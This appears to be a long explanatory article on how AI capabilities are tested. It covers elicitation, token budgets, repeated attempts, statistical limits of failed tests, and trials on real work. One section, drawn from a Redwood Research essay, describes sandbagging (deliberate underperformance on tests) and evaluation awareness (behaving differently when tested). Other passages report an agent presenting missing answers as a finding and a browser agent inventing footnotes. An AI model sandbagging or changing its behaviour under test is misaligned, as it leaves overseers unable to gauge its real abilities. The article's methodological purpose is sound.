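AISI cites research that found gains from elicitation comparable to those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power. It does not show how much each technique contributed, which is hard to work out because testers often change several at once. For example, the triage replication described earlier changed both the wording of the patient's message and how the chatbot could answer, so its result cannot be attributed to the wording alone.

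The effect of a harness is clearer in the ARC-AGI-3 results, because ARC Prize kept the model and effort setting the same. At high effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score by 45 points and cut the cost by more than half. This difference is probably unusually large, because the Standard harness lacked something that Astra normally relies on.

Further training can reveal an ability that prompts do not bring out. METR (2024) recommended that testers give a model at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent before they conclude that it cannot do something, although METR described this advice as informed guesswork. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that a small model with extra training in cybersecurity solved 7.7% of a set of hacking exercises on the first try, compared with 2.0% for Qwen3-14B, a model of the same size without that training.

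It is hard to say whether the extra training uncovered an ability or created one. The distinction matters little for a model that anyone can download, since an attacker could train it the same way. It matters more when users can reach a model only through its developer's website and cannot train it themselves. Outside evaluators often cannot train such a model either.

### How much a larger budget buys

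Agents use tokens to reason, write commands and read the results, and testers usually limit the number of tokens to control costs. If an agent reaches the limit before it finishes, testers count the attempt as a failure, even though the agent might have succeeded with a higher limit.

AISI and the security company Irregular studied these limits in cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), agents had up to 50 million tokens per attempt. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million. The average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so an ordinary criminal could easily afford the larger budget.

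Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 5 million tokens to 10 million therefore helps about as much as raising it from 25 million to 50 million, with a fifth of the additional tokens. Irregular suggests deciding when extra spending is no longer worth it by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for agents to finish. It falls as more of them succeed, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake.

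Token limits affect long tasks most, because agents tend to need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The budget also changes estimates of time horizons. One recent model's 80% time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million.

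The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A forecaster who extends a trend measured at a fixed small budget could underestimate both how capable models are now and how quickly they are improving.

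These are results from cybersecurity, where an agent can run an attack and see whether it worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks from other fields, with budgets far above the usual ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
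| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. On HealthBench, using hundreds of times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when a model can check its own work. A model can test a program or an exploit, but it cannot work out by thinking longer whether a patient left something out.

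Budgets matter in programming too, but the measured gain depends on the size of the starting budget. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues started from the most generous budgets in common use, where models had already made most of these gains, so the further gains were small.

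An agent that fails after reaching its token limit might not have succeeded with more tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an unnamed model hit the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, yet a much higher limit hardly improved its success rate. Token use is also a poor guide to which model is best. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

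If the score is still rising when the token budget runs out, the result is a lower bound on what the model could do. If the score has leveled off, more tokens are unlikely to help in that setup, though a different scaffold might.

### What repeated tries add

An agent that rarely succeeds may still be useful to someone who can keep trying. Suppose it completes a task in 5% of attempts. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is

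1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A 5% success rate can still pose a risk because repeated attempts cost little. The first success takes 20 attempts on average, which would cost $200 at $10 per attempt, the average in AISI's tests.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, so it often fails when people apply it to an average over many tasks. The specially trained model in *Cyber-Zero* solved 7.7% of the exercises on one try. If each exercise had a 7.7% chance, two tries would solve 14.8%. The actual figure was 9.6%, because the model could solve some exercises fairly reliably and others hardly ever. In the extreme case, a model that averages 5% always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, so 50 tries are no better than one.

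Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one. A hacker knows when a stolen password works, but a patient who receives ten different diagnoses has no easy way to pick the right one. A failed attempt can also prevent later ones, as when an intruder sets off an alarm on the third of 50 tries.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of feedback by letting models submit several answers in the same run. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they were not. Even the smaller gain is a generous estimate, because a run counted as a success if any answer was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

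The same budget can allow one long attempt or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt succeeded 42% of the time, while at least one of ten short attempts succeeded 61% of the time. On FrontierMath, the two methods were nearly equal, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt. Short attempts help when a fresh start might lead to a different answer, but they are of little use if none is long enough to finish the work.

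### What a failed test proves

If a model never succeeds in 30 attempts, its true success rate may still be well above zero. For *n* failures and no successes, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate *p* comes from solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 30 attempts, the limit is about 10%. To bring it down to 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row.

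| Attempts without a success | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Safety tests can miss a harmful ability that a user could reach through repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a harmful task 10% of the time, a tester who makes 30 attempts has about a 4% chance of seeing no success. A test with no successes therefore cannot rule out a rate at which a criminal making 30 attempts would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

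Many studies give the model only a few attempts at each task because they are designed to measure its average score over the whole benchmark. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks can give a good estimate of that average. But if the model fails all five attempts at the one task that matters most, such as a step in making a weapon, its true success rate on that task might still be almost half.

The limit also applies only to the setup that the testers used. It accounts for bad luck, but not for failures caused by a confusing prompt or a missing tool. A model that refuses a dangerous request may also be able to carry it out. Sometimes the company running the model has configured it badly, and then even three hundred failures are not strong evidence about how the model would perform if configured well. The International Network warns in its guidance that providers may run the same model with different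 memory limits or with its internal numbers rounded to save money, and it advises testers to check that their first results roughly agree with published ones.

### What people could extract and what the model might do

How hard testers need to push a model depends on what they want to rule out. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, distinguishes how much a human adversary could get out of the model from how dangerous the model might become in use if something in its situation brings out behaviour that the tests did not.

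Testers answer the question about people by standing in for the adversary. The essay describes a hypothetical team of 100 full-time contractors who try to get a model to help with terrorism. If they fail despite being more numerous and more skilled than the lone attackers they represent, those attackers will probably fail too. AISI similarly matches its experiments to the skill, expertise and computing power of different kinds of attacker. An amateur may know only how to write a prompt, whereas a government could have a custom scaffold and a very large budget.

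This reasoning works only while conditions stay the same. No company can hire a team that represents every programmer who will work on a freely downloadable model over the next five years. The developer can repeat the tests when better methods appear, but if the results are bad, it can withdraw the model only if it has kept it on its own computers. It cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

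Even skilled testers can underestimate a model's ability, because the model may not perform as well as it can. It might have learned to avoid harmful tasks, or to imitate a human expert when another method would work better. It might also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. In all these cases the score is too low, and more attempts make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

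Developers often begin by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have trained to comply with every request. This training should remove a general reluctance to do harm if it included some dangerous tasks. It may not remove sandbagging that is limited to a few important tests, because the behaviour would appear too rarely during training to be corrected.

Training the model directly on the dangerous task is a stronger method, but it depends on two conditions. First, the model must underperform on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, or training will have nothing to correct. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training won't fix the problem. Second, the training must reward better performance. If human examples set the standard,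 training doesn't reward the model for doing better than the humans. Human graders may also give full marks to work well below the model's best.

The essay's author thought that the models of the time could not sandbag selectively and reliably, and did not conclude that sandbagging was common. The essay describes signs that could reveal it, such as a model solving hard problems but failing easy ones of the same kind, or departing suddenly from the trend set by earlier models. Both signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because models that are not sandbagging also have uneven abilities, and trends for particular skills are hard to predict. The author's judgement also needs new evidence with each generation of models.

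Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes a related problem. If a model behaves differently when it notices signs of a test, its results may not carry over to ordinary use. The test might understate a dangerous skill because the model held it back, or overstate how careful the model usually is. Unlike sandbagging, such a change in behavior does not require a plan to deceive.

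Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and the International Network recommends reporting any they find. But a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this unstated awareness, so a transcript with no mention of a test is only weak evidence that the model was unaware of it. It helps to make tests more realistic and to compare a model's behavior on the same task with and without obvious signs of a test.

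### Old models and missing settings in published research

Most people learn what AI can do from other people's studies, often without knowing which model or settings the researchers used. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in such studies lag behind the best available ones. They searched a database of academic papers published from 2022 to early 2026 and found 112,303 possible matches. They then used a language model to identify 18,574 that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming.

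The best model tested in a paper was often weaker than the best one publicly available at the time of the test. Among the 12,668 papers where this comparison was possible, the median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on guesses about dates. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a test date. For the others, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. This may be partly because researchers who report dates take more care to use recent models. But if many of the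 other tests took place more than 180 days before publication, the audit compared the models they used with ones that did not yet exist, which would exaggerate the gap.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. Many papers identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", which has run on many different models. The audit counted these papers as tests of GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead took the date into account, the median fell to 9.01 points. So researchers tend to test models that are behind the best available, but it is unclear whether the typical delay is closer to three months or nine.

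The papers often leave out settings as well. Of the 524 full texts on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, does badly at diagnosis without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract states that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper headline shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who trusts the headline then believes something false, or at least untested, about the products now on sale.

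They also illustrate how small disadvantages could add up. If each of nine aspects of a setup preserved 90% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, only 39% would remain. Their worked example for programming ends at about 12%, but four of its steps change the model as well as the named setting, so the example is better treated as a warning than as a measurement of the setup's effect.

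Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a study is not necessarily wrong because it tested a model behind the frontier. They did not repeat any of the studies, and a newer model might fail in the same way. They also did not find, by the criteria they had set in advance, that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. Their audit uses a far larger sample than Bowman's and supports his complaint that researchers generalise from old models, but it does not show that the literature as a whole is too pessimistic.

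### What a report has to state

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors, and the International Network and McFadyen and colleagues make similar recommendations. Much of the missing information would take only a few lines. To use a claim about what a model can or cannot do, a reader needs to know:

- **The model and the date.** This means the exact version, the company that ran it and when the test took place. "ChatGPT" is not enough.
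- **The setup.** This includes the prompt, the tools, the scaffold and what the model could remember between turns. Testers should also say whether safeguards were on, because a refusal is not an inability.
- **The budget.** Readers need the reasoning setting and the limits on tokens, time and money, as well as whether the score was still rising at the limit.
- **The number of tries.** A report should say how many attempts each task got, whether one success was enough, and whether the model learned that an answer was wrong.
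- **The tuning.** Testers should list the setups they tried and confirm that the final tasks played no part in choosing between them.
- **The uncertainty.** Every score needs a margin of error, and a score of zero needs the highest rate that the test could not rule out.
- **Signs of an invalid result.** These include cheating, unexplained refusals and remarks by the model about being tested.

A claim should also be no broader than the test behind it. Someone could cite one of Astra's scores to argue that "AI can solve unfamiliar games" and the other to argue that "AI still struggles with unfamiliar games." A usable claim would be that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games when it could keep only its own notes, and 98.6% when the harness also preserved its reasoning.

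## Trials on real work

Much paid work has no single correct answer, so a client or an editor has to judge whether a floor plan or an article is good enough. To find out whether a model can do such work, testers give it tasks that people were paid to do, along with the same files, and ask someone who would use the result whether they would accept it. The original worker's version is the standard. These trials are slow and expensive because a person has to examine everything the model produces, and most are small.

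### One researcher's job

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do parts of his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the three tasks he chose, all of which he expected to be hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and counted it as done only if he would use the result himself.

He first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild the web page for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation. The model has more than forty adjustable settings. Claude Code had the academic paper, the original page with its documentation, and descriptions of the graphs. It quickly built a working website, but many of its predictions were far from the official ones, and it showed much lower growth in world output. Claude Code also left out the feature for comparing scenarios.

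Ho then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data behind his newsletter article summarizing how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, along with earlier articles as a guide to style. Claude's first draft had no graphs and skipped some of the survey questions. Ho sent back about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues do with his own drafts. Claude added graphs and links, but so many small errors remained that Ho would rather have started from scratch.

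His last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform, which takes him about two hours of dull work. Claude, running as a browser extension, could not copy the whole text at once, so it read it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

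Ho also forecast when an AI would succeed at each task on its first try:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the GATE page | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Writing the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publishing the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing an article much easier than building the web page, but he expects AI to master article writing later. AI developers have more reason to work on programming because it employs about 1.7 million people in the United States at a median salary of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writers at roughly $70,000. Good writing is also harder to score, which makes it harder to train for. Ho could extrapolate METR's time horizons to forecast when AI would manage the web page, but he had only his own judgement for the article.

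The publishing forecast may become outdated soonest. Ho cites METR's finding that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures but growing about as fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The test requires models to click on the right things on the screen. Success in the game may not carry over to publishing on Substack, but it weakens any claim that agents are still as clumsy as the ones Ho tried.

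Even success on all three tasks would not mean that AI could replace Ho. If a model wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the staff would shift to asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho also notes that a more skilled user might have got better results. His failed attempts therefore show what a busy and fairly experienced user could get from these products in under an hour. The models could do more than that, but many employers would see similar results.

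### Eleven tasks and six models

Epoch followed this with a larger trial, the Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

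In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

Some of the failures were errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code worked, so a test of programming skill would not have revealed the mistake. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's style, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

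Epoch removed basic charting from the trial because a model could already do it. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This affects how to read the 65%, because a trial that drops each task once a model masters it will always be left with tasks that models fail. Its score can stay low for years even as more tasks are automated.

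In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither met the employee standard. That same month, OpenAI claimed that its new Astra beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Hong's result is consistent with this claim, because a model can be better and cheaper than its rival and still not meet the employee standard.

### Why partial credit misleads

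Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average rubric score is 95%, but the chance that a report meets all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The model would have to meet each requirement 96.6% of the time to produce a fully acceptable report half the time, and 99.5% of the time to produce one nine times out of ten. Small gains in reliability near 100% can therefore matter more to an employer than large gains in the middle of the scale.

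Real mistakes are seldom independent, so an average score alone is a poor guide to how many reports are acceptable. An average of 95% could mean that every report misses one of its twenty requirements, which leaves none fully acceptable, or that one report in twenty fails every requirement and the rest are perfect, which leaves 95% acceptable.

Rubric items also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may be earning the easier points. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

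Partial credit is still useful for following progress while almost every attempt fails outright. Flawed work can save time too, if someone can check it quickly. Say a task takes a person *T* hours, and instructing the model and checking its work takes *c* hours. If the result is acceptable with probability *p*, and the person otherwise does the whole task again, the expected time is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

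This is less than *T* when *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. With half an hour of instruction and checking, using the agent for Ho's two-hour publishing job would save time on average if it succeeded more than a quarter of the time. An article full of subtle errors takes much longer to check, so the model would have to be much more reliable. The calculation assumes that the person catches every bad result and that a failed attempt does no damage. The second assumption would have been false if Atlas had pressed the button.

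### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, applies the same method to freelance work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240, including 3D models, architectural plans, videos, music and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The developers left out physical work and anything that required talking to the client.

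In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), three trained evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. In October 2025, the best agent's rate was only 2.5%. Scale Labs lists amateurish work in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7% and file problems in 17.6%, with some projects failing in more than one way. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data collection.

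By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%, though the published figures differ slightly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, based on the 218 of 240 projects that the evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. That corresponds to 35 passes, and the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 passes out of 240. The most likely explanation is that the evaluators later scored the missing projects and passed three of them. These differences are small compared with the rise from 2.5%.

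The models may not account for all of that rise, because the setup also changed. Agents in the original test could spend up to $30 on each project, while the newer ones could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the money ran out. GPT-5.5 also had the improved setup but reached only 6.3%, so the setup alone cannot explain Fable 5's score.

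If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 allowed on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of about $633. Most runs ended below the limit, so the actual cost was lower, and it would be lower still for a client who used the model only for the kinds of work it does well. But clients do not know in advance which projects will succeed, so an automation rate of 15.8% does not mean that they could save money on 15.8% of projects.

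Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate will become more informative as models pass more projects.

### Why the scores disagree

Results are much better on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations that hundreds of experts helped write. Professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 reached parity with the human experts. The same model had an automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

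AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects from Artificial Analysis, scatters the information a model needs across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

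GDPx is a test from SemiAnalysis, a research and consulting firm that covers the chip and AI industries. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe its 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. They built the tasks with 14 specialist data suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12%, when the test came out on 1 November. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%.

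| Trial | What the model works on | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks, with a new employee's background information | Epoch would accept the work from an employee | Nothing acceptable without revision; 65% of criteria met (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects with the client's brief and files | A reasonable client would accept it as at least equal to the freelancer's work | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
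| GDPval | Clearly specified tasks from many occupations | Experts rate it as good as a professional's work | Parity with experts (GPT-5.2) |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks spread over thousands of files | The work meets every criterion | 3% (Fable 5) |
| GDPx | 206 specialist tasks | All-or-nothing grading in law and finance, with partial credit as an alternative | 12% at launch (Opus 5.5), then 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

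Part of the disagreement comes from how much testers sort the material beforehand. Ho argues that GDPval's tasks are too clean and self-contained to represent ordinary work. In AA-Briefcase, a model has to find the relevant facts before it can use them. Weaker models miss important files, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. An employee who has spent months on a project already knows many of those details.

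Ho also cites AI's muted economic effects as a sign that GDPval is misleading. This is a weaker argument, because companies can take years to reorganise around a tool that works. The contrast between GPT-5.2's results on GDPval and on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence, since it does not depend on how quickly anyone adopts the model. However, the contrast partly reflects the kind of work tested, because many of the Index's freelance projects require 3D, video or design software that GPT-5.2 was bad at operating.

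On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. According to the Center for AI Safety, models cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder may hold for software but not for freelance work in general.

Scores depend heavily on the pass rule. Under AA-Briefcase, a model gets no credit for a project if it misses one criterion, while GDPval requires only that the work be as good as an expert's, which may itself contain mistakes. A careful consultant might also miss one item on a long list, so without a human score under the same rule, we can't tell from the 3% how far the model is from a professional. But with a pass rate that low, someone would have to check nearly everything the model produced.

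Who does the judging matters as well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human one. It then greatly overrated newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. One architecture project illustrates its mistakes. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. A judge could see this only by opening the 3D model in design software, which AI agents still do badly. OpenAI likewise found that its automatic grader for GDPval agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one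 another.

The problem may get worse as developers train models against AI graders. Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will value, even when the user wanted something else. This is his impression from using the model and reading other users' reports, but it is a reason to be wary of any score on real work that no human judged.

GDPx scores also mix inability with refusal. Safety filters sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as intended). Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without these fields and with partial credit in law and finance, and argue that either ranking could be the "correct" one. A refusal is a failure for a company choosing a product, but it doesn't show whether the underlying model could do the task for someone who got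 past the filters. Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads in biology, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably because its competitors refuse more often.

Kan and colleagues also criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, since AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their own choice suits a reader who wants to know how the best models do on the most valuable problems, but it is less useful for estimating how much ordinary office work AI could take over. SemiAnalysis presents the test's difficulty as its main attraction, so a low score partly reflects the decision to build a hard test.

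PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that on a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, agents completed about one in four assignments from working professionals. The researchers built the benchmark to check predictions that AI would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

Completing a quarter of such work falls far short of that, but it would have been remarkable a few years ago.

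### Judging research done by AI

Some of the most serious warnings about AI assume that models will soon improve AI by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early results on InnovationEval, another Epoch test, that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

Another possible test would be to give agents the questions behind unpublished papers, whose answers they could not have read, and ask the researchers who wrote the papers to judge the results. These researchers would be well placed to spot a weak experiment, though they might also prefer their own approach. The larger problem would be the small number of cases, because few scientists have time for such work. If agents were tested on two papers and the researchers rejected both results, the true success rate could still be as high as 78%, by the calculation used earlier for failed tests. How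 the agents failed could be more informative than the count, as it was at Epoch, where Astra's code ran but its experiment was badly designed.

### How individual users test models

People who use AI every day often keep a set of their own tasks to try on each new model. Private tasks are unlikely to appear in training data, and the person who wrote them knows what a good answer looks like. But informal tests vary widely in what they can show.

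Before Fable 5.2 was released, Mollick asked it to make the most impressive thing he could share with his readers (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). From a single prompt, it produced a video with a twist ending, which he thought was about as good as a human expert's work. He concluded that the model was almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. In the same month, Hong found that the model did not meet Epoch's standard. Mollick's request could be met with anything the model does well, while an employer needs a particular piece of work. So although his test is good evidence of how well the model can perform, it is weak evidence of how often the model does what someone needs.

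Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tested GPT-6 Astra much more heavily before its release, using more than 20 billion tokens on its writers' own projects. They built about a dozen tools, some of which replaced software they had been paying for, and concluded that the model could do the work of an AI engineer. These were real tasks with users who cared about the results. But the writers say they wrote about Astra because OpenAI gave them the most generous trial limits. Few customers could run the same test, and a developer that gives free access has some influence over which model gets attention.

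Every's *a split verdict on fable vs astra* reports that one company's team was divided after comparing Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra. Kan and colleagues think that opinions on social media mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with, because few users give it problems hard enough to reveal its limits. Zvi reports that many users dislike GPT-6.2 Astra because it solves extremely hard problems but misunderstands what they want. For someone with ordinary work to do, this misunderstanding is a product failure rather than a matter of taste.

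#### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what came back. It often shows why a result occurred when the finished work cannot. Claude's browser extension reported that a menu had not opened when Ho could see it open on his screen, so the failure did not come from misunderstanding the task. Astra's pilot experiment appeared to have produced a finding until someone noticed the token limit. A transcript can also show that a model passed by copying an answer it found in the files.

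Long runs can produce too much text for testers to read in full. At 250 words a minute, reading 20 billion tokens would take more than a century. Even if nine-tenths of the text were repetition, the rest would take more than ten years. Testers therefore have to read a sample, which should include successes because people are less likely to question a result they like.

#### A small test to run at home or at work

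1. Choose ten tasks you have finished recently and still have the files for. Include routine ones, and leave out anything confidential. Keep the set private.
2. Before running anything, write down what the result must contain for you to use it, and how long the task took you.
3. Give the model what you would give a new colleague. Record the exact version, settings, tools and time limit. Use copies of your files and a test account, so that an agent cannot publish, send or delete anything that matters.
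4. Run each task three times, starting from a new conversation each time.
5. Mark each result as usable, usable after repairs, or unusable, and note how long checking and repairs took. If you are comparing models, ask someone to hide their names first.
6. Read the transcripts of the failures and of a few successes. If your instructions caused a failure, correct them and run that task again for every model.
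7. Repeat the whole set when a new model comes out, and run the old model again on the same day if you can. Add harder tasks when the models pass everything, but keep some of the old ones to catch any that get worse.

Repeated attempts show whether a model is dependable. A model that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about half the time, so one good result doesn't justify no longer checking its work. But trying ten tasks three times each gives less evidence about a model's overall ability than trying thirty different tasks. If a model can do seven of the ten, it could plausibly do anywhere from about 35% to 93% of similar tasks. A test this small can reveal a large improvement or a task that a model fails every time, but it can't distinguish between two models of similar quality.

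Having only one judge is also a weakness, because you may mark down a good solution that differs from yours or accept an error you would have made yourself. If a colleague judges a few of the results separately, you can see how much the scores depend on your taste. The scores also depend on your skill at giving instructions, which will probably improve between releases. Rerunning the old model helps you account for this, because any improvement in its score must come from you, from chance or from a change in the product around it.

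## Controlled experiments with people who use AI

Someone who tests a model on tasks they have already finished knows what a good result looks like. Many claims about risk concern people who don't, such as a patient with a new symptom or a novice who wants to make a dangerous virus. To find out what a model does for such people, researchers give it to some participants and not to others, then compare the results. Researchers often call this an uplift study.

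### How an uplift experiment works

1. Researchers recruit people like those the claim is about, for example novices rather than trained biologists.
2. They assign each person at random to one of two groups. One group may use the model. The control group works with ordinary tools, usually the internet without AI.
3. Before they see any results, they register a primary outcome, which is the one measure by which they will judge the experiment.
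4. Where possible, the work goes to a scorer who doesn't know which group it came from.
5. They compare the groups and calculate how large a difference chance alone could produce.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. They may be more motivated or already better at the work, and a simple comparison of users and non-users would mix those differences with the model's effect. Choosing the outcome measure in advance matters because researchers who measure many things will usually find a difference somewhere. If the model has no effect and researchers test 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

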